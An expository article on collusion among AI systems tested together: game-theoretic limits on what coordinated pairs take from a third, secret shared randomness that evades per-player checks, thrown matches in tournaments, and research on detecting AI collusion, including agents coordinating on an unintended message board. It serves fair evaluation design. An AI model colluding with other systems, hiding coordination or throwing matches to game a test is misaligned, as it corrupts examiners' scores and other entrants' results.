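# Collusion Between AI Systems Under Test and Its Effect on the Fairness of Testing a Third

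## How several systems are tested together, and what counts as collusion

When an examiner tests several AI systems in the same game, market or tournament, two or more of them collude if they coordinate their choices to raise their joint result. Every system's score in such a test depends on what the others do, so when two systems collude, a third system's score may reflect their coordination more than its own ability.

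### Why examiners seat several systems together

An examiner can test arithmetic or translation with one system and a list of questions. Tests of negotiation, bluffing, bidding or setting prices against competitors need other participants, because a good move depends on how the others respond, and they adapt to what the system does. Examiners usually fill these roles with other AI systems, often rival entrants, because a system that found the weak point of a scripted opponent would look like a skilled negotiator. The set of systems that take part in one run of a test is its line-up.

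Scoring takes several forms. Some tests count points in a shared game. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, use a four-player bluffing card game in which the last survivor earns three points, a player who exposes a bluff earns two, and a player who drops out loses two. In a round robin, every entrant plays every other and the examiner counts the wins. Open arenas keep a running rating. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live arena for language models, reports each entrant's win rate and its TrueSkill rating, an estimate of skill from match results, and ranks entrants only after at least 30 or 50 matches, depending on the game. In a simulated market, each system runs a firm and is scored on its final profit.

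None of these scores comes from an answer key. Each one measures a system against its company.

### Fairness, validity and difficulty

A test of this kind is fair if two equally able systems have the same expected score, regardless of which other systems are tested with them. Its validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the examiner wants to measure. Its difficulty is how low the expected score is for a system of a given ability when tested with a given group of other systems.

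An invented game shows how the choice of systems to test together affects all three. Three systems, A, B and C, each privately name one of the other two. If two of them name each other, they get 45 points each and the third gets nothing. If no two systems name each other, each gets 30.

This is a constant-sum game (zero-sum if the constant is zero): the payoffs add up to the same total, so whatever one player gains, the others together lose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The naming game has more than one. If all three players name at random, each averages 30 and none can improve on that alone. If A and B name each other while C names at random, again no player can gain by changing only its own choice, but C gets nothing. A player's guaranteed value is the average score it can secure whatever the others do, even if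 they act together. Here it is zero, because the other two can always name each other. In other games the guaranteed value is closer to an equal share, and the difference between them limits how much a pair can take from a third player.

If the three systems can talk before they name partners, the game tests persuasion. Suppose that C and its companions are equally persuasive, that each companion chooses its partner based on the talk, and that a pair forms in every round. C then belongs to the pair in two rounds out of three and averages 30. A more persuasive system in C's place might find a partner in four rounds out of five and average 36.

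If two very persuasive systems that still choose independently replace the companions, the original C might find a partner in one round out of three and average 15, while the better system might find one in one round out of two and average 22.5. The test is harder, but the better system still scores higher. If A and B instead always name each other, C scores zero, and so does any system that takes its place, however persuasive. The test is then as hard as it can be, and the score no longer gives any information about persuasion.

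Comparisons can also be unfair when the opponents are honest. In the example, the better system scores 22.5 against strong opponents, and the weaker one scores 30 against ordinary ones. One of the two usual remedies is to test every system against the same opponents. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which compares language models at board games, also ran three simpler algorithms through 60 three-player matches each against pairs of language models. All three algorithms played the same games against the same opponents, from the same starting positions and seats.

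The other remedy is to correct for the strength of the opposition, as Elo ratings do. Elo ratings assume that a player's chance of beating an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of social games for language models, tested this assumption across 18 competitive games by re-estimating each model's rating separately against the top three, middle four and bottom three models in the ranking. The ratings changed little. This is evidence against the worry that every multi-player score merely reflects which opponents a model happened to face. It is weaker evidence about collusion, because the check groups opponents by strength, and an alliance between two particular models would distort results only in games that include both.

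Neither remedy fully deals with an alliance. If C and a fourth system D each play the same number of games against A and B, the comparison between C and D is fair, though it may be uninformative. Comparing C with A is still unfair, even when every possible line-up occurs equally often, because A never plays against its own alliance with B.

An examiner could instead rate pairs. *Game Arena* (2026) does this for Werewolf, a game of hidden teams, where coordination within a team is not a fault because it is part of the skill being tested. Eight models make 28 possible pairs. The pairs' Elo ratings ran from 0 to 231, with many only a few points apart, and 48 per cent of the possible pair-against-pair comparisons had no data. Rating pairs needs far more games than rating individuals.

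### Who gains, and how the coordination arises

The naming game shows the simplest pattern, in which A and B coordinate against C and C's score understates its ability. Scores can also be inflated. In a round robin, A may lose to C on purpose and play everyone else at full strength, which is unfair to the entrants that had to beat A honestly. C need not take part in the arrangement or even detect it.

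All three systems can also coordinate so that every score rises. This is impossible in a constant-sum game, but many tests are not constant-sum. Three sellers in a simulated market can all keep their prices high at the buyers' expense, and high profit is then no longer a sign of competitive skill. *MINDGAMES* includes a three-player version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. Coordination of this kind gives no system an advantage over the others in its trio, but it distorts comparisons between trios, because a system with cooperative companions will outscore an equally able system whose companions competed hard.

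Collusion is commonly divided into explicit and tacit forms, according to how the coordination arises. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), a study of malicious groups of agents on social platforms, describes explicit coordination as working through direct messages or central control, and tacit coordination as arising from shared incentives or mutual adaptation without direct communication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adds observation and imitation as tacit routes, and warns that the distinction is less clear for AI agents, which communicate differently from people.

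Dividing explicit collusion further is useful for testing, because the two types need different countermeasures. In prior arrangement, one designer enters two programs built to help each other, or two designers make a deal that their programs carry out. In agreement during play, the systems themselves propose and accept a pact after the game has begun. Removing the message channel makes a pact during play much harder to reach, but it does not stop two programs that already contain the same plan.

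AI systems can coordinate tacitly, without a plan or a communication channel. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Mibuari and colleagues, 2022) describes the concern that pricing algorithms trained by trial and error learn to set collusive prices from profit feedback alone. Copies of one system may also coordinate because they share the same habits. In these cases, an examiner may not find an agreement to prohibit or a designer to blame.

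### A formal definition

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats collusion as one of three ways in which groups of AI systems fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict, and distinguishes them by the agents' incentives. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett et al., 2023) offers a more precise definition for scoring a test. It defines collusion for partially observable stochastic games, a general class of games in which several players act over time and each sees only part of the situation. Zeng and Rudzicz restate this definition in an appendix.

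It compares two joint policies. A joint policy is the full set of strategies that all the players follow; call the baseline π and the alternative π′. Let U<sub>i</sub>(π) be the total reward that player i should expect under π, with later rewards counting for less if the game discounts them. Let K be the set of colluders and V the set of victims. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if three conditions hold:

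- K and V have no member in common, K has at least two members and V at least one (K ∩ V = ∅, |K| ≥ 2, V ≠ ∅);
- every colluder does better than in the baseline: U<sub>j</sub>(π′) > U<sub>j</sub>(π) for every j in K;
- every victim does worse: U<sub>i</sub>(π′) < U<sub>i</sub>(π) for every i in V.

Strong collusion requires in addition that both π and π′ be Nash equilibria.

In the naming game without talk, one possible baseline is that all three name at random. If A and B switch to naming each other, their expected scores rise from 30 to 45 each and C's falls from 30 to 0. The baseline and the pairing are both equilibria, so the collusion is strong. In another baseline, A names B, B names C and C names A. Each still gets 30, but A could gain by naming C, so this baseline is not an equilibrium and the pairing of A and B is only weakly collusive relative to it.

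The extra requirement is useful because none of the three conditions requires coordination. Suppose the developers of A and B each repair a flaw in their own system without knowing what the other is doing. A and B score higher and C scores lower, which meets the conditions for weak collusion. Strong collusion excludes this case because, if A could profit by repairing a flaw alone, the baseline was not an equilibrium.

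Requiring an equilibrium is demanding in practice, however. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for weak collusion, because language models need not play Nash equilibria and checking for one would take an analysis the paper does not include. In their experiments, they offer models secret tools for cooperating and compare the same models with and without a tool, which changes only what the allied pair can see. This comparison is a reasonable substitute for the equilibrium condition. Because the weak definition does not control for individual skill, an examiner who uses it has to hold skill constant through the design of the test.

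### What the definition leaves out

This definition does not depend on intent, secrecy, messages or rule-breaking, which are central to other definitions. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* both define collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules or aims of a system's designer, though the latter adds that AI systems may collude without explicit malicious intent.

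The omission looks right for judging fairness to a third system, because C scores zero in the naming game whether A and B hide their alliance or announce it. Intent is also hard to establish from the record. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studies ways of detecting collusion from models' internal activations. In one of its environments, the models put their coordination into words in the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

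The essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* raises another objection to the definition, which is that everyone thinks of themselves as the victim. In its example, an untrusted agent tries to break into a data centre, and a monitoring system catches it and alerts a human auditor, who shuts the agent down. Judged by outcomes, the monitor and the auditor have colluded against the agent. One reader replies that collusion simply means a secret agreement, but the discussion also includes a counterexample. People called it collusion when a group of OpenAI agents coordinated on an unintended message board, even though investigators from METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to evade detection by humans.

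The objection is valid, though limited. The definition identifies an effect on scores, but an examiner still needs rules that determine which alliances are legitimate, as the rules of Werewolf do for its teams.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) fixes the baseline for collusion in advance, at the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Players collude if they keep their payoffs above that level by threatening to retaliate against any player who deviates, while a third party's welfare falls below its own equilibrium level. The third party does not have to be a player, so price-fixing by all three sellers in a market can count as collusion against the buyers. Under the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, it counts only if the buyers are also players.

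The requirement that every colluder gain leaves a more awkward gap for testing. A program that deliberately loses matches so that an ally can win the tournament lowers its own score, so it falls outside the definition unless the examiner counts the ally's success as part of its reward. Yet the pair's joint result may rise, and the other entrants are harmed exactly as they would be by an alliance that benefited both partners. The fixed division into colluders and victims is also a simplification. Rose and colleagues allow for agents that collude in one period and not in the next, so a system may gain from an alliance early in a game and lose from another one later.

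## What two coordinated players can take from a third

The naming game is an extreme case because any two players who name each other take everything. In most games, a pair can take less. Game theorists have worked out how much a pair can take and what the two players must share to take it.

### Equilibrium play against one opponent and against two

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can protect its score by its own play alone. Von Neumann proved this in 1928 as the minimax theorem, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, take as their starting point. Let M be the table of the first player's payoffs, and let x and y be the two players' mixed strategies, meaning the probabilities with which each chooses its moves. Then

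max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> x<sup>T</sup>My = min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> x<sup>T</sup>My = V.

The left side is the highest average the first player can guarantee when its opponent knows x and replies optimally. The right side is the lowest average the opponent can hold the first player to when the opponent must reveal y first. Because the two are equal, neither player is worse off for revealing its strategy first, and the first player averages at least V against any opponent if it uses its optimal strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, V is 0, and a player that chooses each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 against any opponent.

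In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. At a Nash equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by changing its strategy, so it cannot hurt the first player either. This no longer follows with three players, A, B and C. A can change its strategy so that C's score falls and B's rises while its own stays the same. A and B can also change their strategies together, which a Nash equilibrium does not rule out because its definition covers only changes by one player at a time. Hughes and colleagues note that the minimax theorem has no general counterpart beyond two players.

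A system that averages less than V over a long two-player test has played below the optimum, but in a three-player test, a system can play its part of an equilibrium perfectly and still score below its equilibrium value.

### The odd-one-out game

A small constructed game shows how two coordinated players can take from a third. A, B and C each secretly pick 0 or 1. If one player's pick differs from the other two, that player loses 2, which the others split equally. If all three pick the same number, nobody gains or loses.

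Suppose each player tosses its own fair coin. All three agree in a quarter of the rounds, and each player is the odd one out in another quarter. C loses 2 a quarter of the time, gains 1 half of the time and otherwise gets nothing, so it averages 0. The same holds for A and B. This is a Nash equilibrium because whichever number a player picks, it averages 0 against two independent fair coins.

Now suppose A and B toss one coin out of C's sight and both play the result. C matches them in half of the rounds and gets 0. In the other half, it is the odd one out and loses 2. C therefore averages −1 per round whatever it plays, and A and B average +0.5 each.

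C loses only because A and B share a secret, not because anyone's skill has changed. C plays exactly as before, and A and B each still pick 0 half of the time, so an examiner who looked at each player's moves separately would find no difference. The examiner can detect the secret only by comparing A's moves with B's. They now match in every round, whereas two independent fair coins would match ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

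Without shared randomness, the pair cannot hold C below 0 once C knows how they play. Let A pick 1 with probability p and B with probability q, independently. If C picks 0, it gains 1 when A and B differ and loses 2 when both pick 1, so its average is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − 2pq = p + q − 4pq.

Let s = p + q. Since pq is never more than s²/4, this average is at least s(1 − s), which is zero or more when s is at most 1. If s is above 1, the same argument applies with the numbers swapped, and C should pick 1. So C avoids any loss by picking the number A and B favour on average.

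The condition that C knows how A and B play is important. If A and B always pick 0 out of habit, a C that tosses a coin averages −1, just as it does against the secret coin. But C can learn the habit and start picking 0 too, after which it averages 0, whereas it can't learn to predict a secret coin that is tossed anew each round. In a test of only a few rounds, C may not have time to notice the habit, and it can then lose as much as it would against a shared secret.

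The secret coin also needs no enforcement, because neither partner has a reason to cheat. If A picks the opposite of the agreed number, it is the odd one out half the time and its average falls from +0.5 to −0.5. If the coin is treated as part of their strategies, the arrangement is therefore collusion in the strong sense of Foxabbott and colleagues.

### Teams with and without a coordination device

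*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) began the general theory of such games. It studies a team of players with identical payoffs against a single adversary, where the team members can agree on their strategies but must randomise independently. A team-maxmin strategy is the set of independent strategies that gives the team the highest average payoff against the adversary's best reply. The main result, as summarised in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019), is that any such strategy forms a Nash equilibrium together with a suitable reply by the adversary, and that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team.

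An allied pair without shared randomness can therefore guarantee itself no more than its best ordinary equilibrium. That can still be a great deal, as in the naming game, where A and B only have to agree to name each other. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) shows that a team's worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than its best, even with three players, two moves each and payoffs of only 0 or 1. So a pair can gain just by agreeing on which equilibrium to play.

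Shared randomness can increase what two coordinated players take from a third. Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as the team's guaranteed payoff with correlated moves divided by its guaranteed payoff without them, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. They prove that with n players and m moves each, this ratio never exceeds m<sup>n−2</sup>. Some games reach that limit, while in others the ratio is 1 and correlation doesn't help the team. For three players with two moves each the limit is 2, which the odd-one-out game reaches. If A and B pool their winnings in that game, their joint payoff runs from −1 to +2. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the payoff they can guarantee is 1/3 without the secret coin and 2/3 with it. The third player's exposure can be greater in games with more moves, since the limit for three players with ten moves each is 10.

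The shared randomness has to be hidden from the adversary. If C could see the shared coin in the odd-one-out game, it would copy the result and average 0. Schulman and Vazirani use the term "defensive gap" for the loss a team suffers when it has no hidden joint source of randomness.

Players can hide their coordination without sending each other messages during the game. The lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) describe team members who meet beforehand and write several plans, each specifying what every member will do, and put them in separate envelopes. Just before play, they draw one envelope at random and follow the plan inside. They can do this without being in contact if they agree on a common signal, such as the time on a clock, and each feed it into the same random number generator to get the same envelope. Two programs by the same designer could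 easily coordinate this way.

The team's best strategy of this kind is called a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device. In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020) developed methods for computing it for two players who face a third, and gave collusion at a poker table as an example. Finding the best strategy is hard in the worst case (NP-hard), but in the small benchmark games they solved, including simplified poker and liar's dice, a handful of well-chosen plans was often enough to reach the optimum. A colluding pair may therefore need only a short list of plans.

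The pair would gain even more from private messages during play. According to Farina, a team gets least when its members cannot correlate their play at all, at least as much when they agree on plans beforehand, and most when they can talk privately throughout, because they then act as one player. In poker, they could also tell each other their cards.

### Kingmaking in three-player Kuhn poker

An opponent acting alone can also change a third player's score. This is called kingmaking when the opponent's choice decides which of the other players does well. In a tournament, a kingmaker often has to lose a match it could have won, but in one small poker game it can make the choice without lowering its own score.

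Three-player Kuhn poker uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Starting with player 1, each player in turn may check, adding nothing to the pot, or bet one more chip. Once somebody bets, the others either fold, giving up their claim to the pot, or call by adding a chip. Nobody can raise. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins.

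A complete set of strategies for this game consists of 48 probabilities, one for each card and betting situation each player can face. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) fixed 21 of them by ruling out plain errors, such as calling with the 1 or folding the 4 to a bet. They found a pattern for the rest in the output of a learning algorithm and proved that the resulting strategies are Nash equilibria. These may not be all of the game's equilibria.

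In every member of the family, player 1 begins by checking. Player 2 then has some freedom to bet with a weak card, the 1 or the 2. Let β be the larger of its two probabilities of doing so, which can be at most 1/4, and let κ = 1/24 be the probability of any particular deal. The players' average winnings per hand, in chips, are

u<sub>1</sub> = −κ(1/2 + β), u<sub>2</sub> = −κ/2 = −1/48, u<sub>3</sub> = κ(1 + β).

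Player 2's own result does not depend on β. By betting more often with weak cards, player 2 can transfer up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3. At that maximum, player 1's average loss rises by half, from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip per hand. Player 1 cannot improve its result by changing its own strategy.

Player 2 could use this freedom to help a friend even if the examiner rotates the seats. Suppose X, sitting second, bets with weak cards when Y sits third but never when Y sits first. If Y and the remaining player Z alternate between those seats, Y averages 1/96 of a chip more than Z in these hands, though the two are equally skilled. X loses nothing by doing this but also gains nothing, so the arrangement falls outside Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion.

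The amount is small, and Kuhn poker is far simpler than any poker people play. But Szafron and colleagues mention an earlier poker endgame that Chen and Ankenman built so that one player could move value between the others, and point out that the same thing happens in Kuhn poker, though it wasn't designed to allow it.

The family of equilibria also gives a reason not to infer an alliance from a low score. If each player chooses a strategy from a different equilibrium, the combination may not be an equilibrium. In one such combination, player 2 sometimes calls with the 2 to catch a bluff, while player 3 never bluffs with the 1.

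| Strategies | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, player 2 never bets with a weak card | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Equilibrium, player 2 bets with each weak card a quarter of the time | −3 | −2 | +5 |
| Players 2 and 3 use strategies from different equilibria | −2 | −3 | +5 |

*Average winnings per hand, in 96ths of a chip.*

In the last row, player 2 loses as much as player 1 does in the row above, though nobody has colluded and each player's strategy belongs to some equilibrium. Szafron and colleagues show that player 2 can avoid this loss by betting equally often with the 1 and the 2, but the guarantee holds only while the other players stay within the family.

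### Coalitions in Nash and Shapley's poker

More than sixty years earlier, Nash and Shapley, in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, had calculated what two players acting together can take from the third in each seat. They first solved the game for players who act alone, because the customary ethics of poker exclude agreements before play and side payments. They then worked out what happens when two players form a coalition despite that custom.

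The deck contains equal numbers of High and Low cards and is so large that all eight possible deals are equally likely. Each player pays an ante and receives one card. The players may bet once, in a fixed amount. The best card among those who bet wins the pot, and ties split it. If everyone passes, all take back their antes. The figures below assume a bet equal to the ante, and the guaranteed value again assumes that the other two players act together.

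| Seat | Equilibrium value | Guaranteed value | Loss to a coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.0735 | −0.0833 | 0.0098 |
| Second | −0.0479 | −0.0568 | 0.0089 |
| Third | +0.1214 | +0.0156 | 0.1058 |

*Average winnings per hand, in antes.*

The player in the third seat can lose about 87 per cent of its advantage, and Nash and Shapley conclude that it has "by far the most to fear from collusion". Its score is still slightly positive, so a player with a positive score may have faced colluding opponents. A player in either of the other two seats loses little to collusion, largely because it was already doing badly.

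Rotating seats spreads this loss but does not remove it. With three independent players, a system that spends equal time in each seat averages 0. Against a permanent coalition that plays as well as possible, it can guarantee itself an average of about −0.042 of an ante per hand. This loss is much smaller than in the odd-one-out game. The figure assumes that C defends itself optimally and that the partners do not show each other their cards.

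The calculation also contains an early coordination device. In two of the three coalitions, the partners can play optimally by randomising independently. The coalition of the first and third seats cannot, because its best strategy is to follow one joint plan in 8 hands out of 11 and another in the remaining 3. Both partners must know which plan applies, and two envelopes are enough to share that information.

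Whether a coalition can take anything depends on the stakes. When the ante is more than four times the bet, each player can guarantee itself an average of 0 by betting every time, whatever its card and whatever the other two do. Since 0 is also the equilibrium value, a coalition has nothing to take. An examiner who can choose the payoffs may therefore be able to make a game safe from collusion without having to detect or forbid it. The drawback is that a player then needs no judgement to secure its share, so the game measures less.

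### Why agents that learn alone often fail to ally

Two players may fail to form an alliance even when it would benefit both. Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind studied whether agents discover alliances through reinforcement learning, in which each agent adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The obstacle is often a social dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each is tempted to exploit its partner or afraid of being exploited. An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma that the other players' current behaviour creates between two players in a zero-sum game.

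If C always picks 0 in the odd-one-out game, A and B can gain 1 each by both picking 1, which makes C lose 2. If only A picks 1, A becomes the odd one out and loses 2, while B gains 1. If both pick 0, they get nothing. Suppose B picks 1 with probability y. A then averages y − 2(1 − y) by picking 1 and y by picking 0, so picking 0 is better unless y is exactly 1. If A and B are each even slightly unreliable, both learn to pick 0, and C avoids the loss. In the experiments, which used this game with rescaled payoffs under the name Matching, the two learners ended up copying C from every starting point except perfect cooperation.

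C's predictability creates the dilemma. If C tosses a fair coin, A and B average +0.5 each when they agree and −0.5 each when they differ, so neither has reason to fear cooperating. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that alliance dilemmas became more common as the stubborn player's behaviour became more deterministic.

To estimate how common alliance dilemmas are, the researchers generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two moves each. For every game, they tried 11 fixed strategies for the stubborn player, from always choosing one move to always choosing the other. In 54 per cent of the games, at least one of these strategies left the other two players in a social dilemma. Of these games, 12 per cent met a stricter definition, under which steady cooperation must also beat taking turns at exploiting each other. Alliance dilemmas are therefore not rare, but the estimate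 covers a narrow family of games and includes those in which only one of the 11 strategies causes the problem.

Two players who fail to ally can also inflate a third player's score. In a game called Odd One Out, a player who differs from the other two wins a payoff of 1, and if all three make the same move they share it equally. Against a player that never changes its move, two allies randomising independently do best by matching it three-quarters of the time, which gives them 3/8 each on average and leaves it 1/4. If they used a shared coin to decide which of them should differ, they would get 1/2 each on average and leave it nothing. The learners instead tended towards never matching the stubborn player, which then won the whole payoff without showing any ability beyond refusing to change its move.

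The researchers saw the same difficulty in a longer game, Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour and on its turn must give one of them to another player or discard it. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins 1, and players who tie for first place share it. Two players who exchange gifts can beat the third and get 1/2 each, but each would do better by accepting a gift and giving nothing back. Three agents learning independently soon stopped giving and settled into a three-way draw. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied a second agent's behaviour towards it, the second agent learned to give, and the two drew for first place.

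Enforceable contracts removed the need for trust. At each step, every agent could name a partner and propose an action for each of them, and if two agents proposed the same deal, the game enforced it. When only two agents could make contracts, they consistently drew with each other and shut out the third, whose score fell from 1/3 to 0. When all three could, they competed for partners. Alliances also formed under a weaker system that only fined agents for breaking a promise, but the agents gave fewer gifts. They learned to use this weaker system only after the researchers forced some contracts on them during training.

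For an examiner, whether the systems can bind themselves to an agreement can therefore matter as much as whether they can talk. If they cannot, C has some protection against partners who would gain by betraying each other, but none in games like the odd-one-out game with a secret coin, where cheating brings no gain. The protection may also be weaker against language models than against these agents, which began with random behaviour. Hughes and colleagues describe the unsolved problem as learning lasting alliances without human data, and language models learn from a great deal of human data.

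## Thrown matches and the choice of a tournament winner

Many examiners avoid three-player games and rank the entrants by a round robin of two-player matches. A has no partner in its match against C, so if the match is zero-sum, C has a strategy that guarantees it at least the minimax value on average, whatever A does. But C's rank also depends on the match between A and B. If B loses that match on purpose, C can lose the tournament without playing any worse.

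### Measuring a pair's gain

A tournament T is the list of results from a round robin among n entrants, with no draws. A tournament rule r gives each entrant i a chance r<sub>i</sub>(T) of winning the tournament, and these chances add up to 1. Some rules pick the winner from the results alone, while others also use chance, for example by drawing lots to break a tie.

A Condorcet winner is an entrant that beats all the others, and a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always picks such an entrant as the winner. This is a modest requirement because it doesn't apply to tournaments in which every entrant loses at least once.

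Suppose A and B fix the result of their match, which turns T into T′. The pair's gain is

r<sub>A</sub>(T′) + r<sub>B</sub>(T′) − r<sub>A</sub>(T) − r<sub>B</sub>(T).

A rule's manipulability is the most that any pair of entrants, in any tournament, could raise their combined chance of winning by throwing a match between them. The measure does not depend on how the partners divide the gain, so it suits two programs by the same designer, who wins if either program does. Because all the entrants' chances add up to 1, the other entrants together lose exactly as much as the pair gains.

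Altman and Kleinberg proved in 2010 that no Condorcet-consistent rule has a manipulability of zero. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) showed in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* that the lowest possible manipulability for such a rule is one third.

### Why some pair can always gain a third

The proof needs only three entrants. Let A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, and let a, b and c be their chances of being chosen as the winner under the rule, so that a + b + c = 1.

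If A throws its match to B, then B has beaten both of the others, and a Condorcet-consistent rule must give B the title. The chance that A or B wins rises from a + b to 1, a gain of c, which was C's chance of winning. Likewise, B and C gain a if B throws its match to C, and C and A gain b if C throws its match to A. The three gains add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more.

A rule that gives each entrant an equal chance of winning limits each pair's gain to exactly 1/3, and any other rule lets some pair gain more. The proof extends to larger tournaments if the extra entrants lose to all of the original three.

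When A throws its match to B, C still has a win over A and a loss to B, but it no longer has any chance of the title. The organiser cannot prevent this by choosing a cleverer rule, because a rule uses only the results, and an honestly unbeaten B would have produced the same ones. Schneider and colleagues point out that circular results occur at the highest levels of professional sport.

### Knockouts and rankings by wins

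A random knockout places the entrants in a bracket by lot, with byes (free passes to the next round) if there are too few entrants to fill it. Schneider and colleagues prove that under this rule no pair can gain more than 1/3 from fixing a match, however many entrants there are.

Suppose B would beat A but is willing to lose to it. This can help the pair only in brackets where the two meet and where B, after an honest win, would lose to somebody else later. For each such bracket, the proof constructs two others in which the fix gains nothing. Let C be the last entrant that could beat B on B's route to the title. If C's section of the bracket swaps with A's, B loses to C before it can meet A. If C's section swaps with B's instead, then B, if it reaches A, can beat everyone it would meet afterwards and needs no help. The second swap requires some smaller exchanges so that no bracket counts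 twice. The brackets in which the fix helps are therefore at most a third of all brackets.

The three-entrant circle shows why the draw has to be random. One entrant gets a bye to the final and wins the title if all play honestly. A and B gain by fixing their match only when C has the bye. Before the draw, a plan to do so raises their combined chance of the title by 1/3, but once they know C has the bye, the fix raises it from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues therefore advise organisers to publish the bracket as late as possible.

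Rules that give the title to the entrant with the most wins are the worst possible on this measure. If an odd number n of entrants are arranged in a circle and each beats the (n − 1)/2 that follow it, all have the same number of wins. However the rule breaks the tie, at least one pair of neighbours has a combined chance of at most 2/n of taking the title. If the winner of the match between those two throws it instead, the other has the most wins outright and takes the title. The pair's combined chance then rises by at least 1 − 2/n, which is 60 percentage points with 5 entrants and about 90 with 21.

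Leaderboards for AI systems commonly rank entrants by a measure of wins, such as win rate or a rating calculated from results. The worst case requires a tie, and one thrown match won't displace an entrant with a long lead. Thrown matches are a danger when entrants are close together. Suppose 21 equally strong systems play many games against each other, and system B deliberately loses every game to system A. A's expected win rate rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent, or about 17 points on the usual Elo scale. A third system, C, has the same win rate as before but now ranks below A. Gaps that small were common in the Werewolf ranking of *Game Arena*.

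Playing more games between the same systems does not help, because B throws those games too and A's false lead then looks statistically reliable. Adding independent entrants helps because each opponent then counts for less, but a designer can also enter more programs. If 5 of A's 20 opponents lose to it on purpose, its win rate rises to 62.5 per cent. The winners of the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma contest used many helpers in this way.

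An examiner can get the protection of a knockout without discarding most of the results. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, note that a rule's probabilities can also serve as shares of a prize. From a full round robin, an examiner could calculate the proportion of all possible brackets that each system would win and publish that as its score. No pair could then raise its joint score by more than 1/3 by fixing its match. However, most of the weaker systems would score close to zero, so the ranking would give little information about them.

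The upper limit of 1/3 still holds when match results are uncertain, as they often are between real programs. The expected gain is an average over the possible lists of results, and no list allows a gain of more than 1/3. The lower limit may not hold, because its proof uses matches whose outcomes are certain. Schneider and colleagues left open whether some rule could do better when every match might end in an upset.

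### Larger coalitions

Three colluders can gain more than two can. If five entrants are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two, every entrant loses to the two before it. It becomes unbeaten if those two throw their matches against it. There are five such trios, and each entrant belongs to three of them, so a trio's joint chance of winning the tournament averages 3/5 before any collusion. At least one trio therefore starts at 3/5 or less and can gain at least 2/5 by throwing matches. For coalitions of k entrants, the same argument gives a lower bound on the largest gain of (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which approaches 1/2 as k grows.

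Finding a rule that comes close to these bounds has been harder for trios than for pairs. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) describes a rule under which three colluders gain at most 1/2 and two gain at most 1/3. When one or more entrants are close to being unbeaten, the rule divides most of the chance of winning among a few significant entrants. This is a small improvement on the best earlier rule of this kind, which limited trios to a gain of 31/60. Nobody has closed the gap between 1/2 and 2/5. An obvious alternative is a knockout in which entrants meet in threes, with a random choice when the three beat each other in a circle, but Mikšaník and colleagues could prove only a much weaker limit for it, about 0.85.

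### Partners who also want to win

Pennock and colleagues observe that teams throw matches less often than these results suggest. They argue that an entrant rarely values a partner's success as much as its own. The partner may not share the prize as promised, the organiser may punish the entrant for losing deliberately, and the entrant's reputation may suffer.

They represent this reluctance by a number λ. An entrant throws a match only if doing so raises the pair's combined chance of winning the tournament by more than λ times the chance the entrant gives up. It therefore gives its partner's chance 1/(λ + 1) of the weight it gives its own. At λ = 0 it weighs the two chances equally, and at λ = 1 it gives its own chance twice the weight of its partner's.

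In the three-entrant circle with equal chances, A gives up its 1/3 chance of winning by throwing its match, and the pair's combined chance rises from 2/3 to 1. Throwing the match is therefore attractive whenever λ is below 1, and Pennock and colleagues show that no Condorcet-consistent rule can prevent this. With a computer, they found rules that deter every pair at λ = 1 for up to six entrants, and they conjecture that such rules exist for any number. The earlier rules they examined deter pairs only if λ grows in proportion to the number of entrants.

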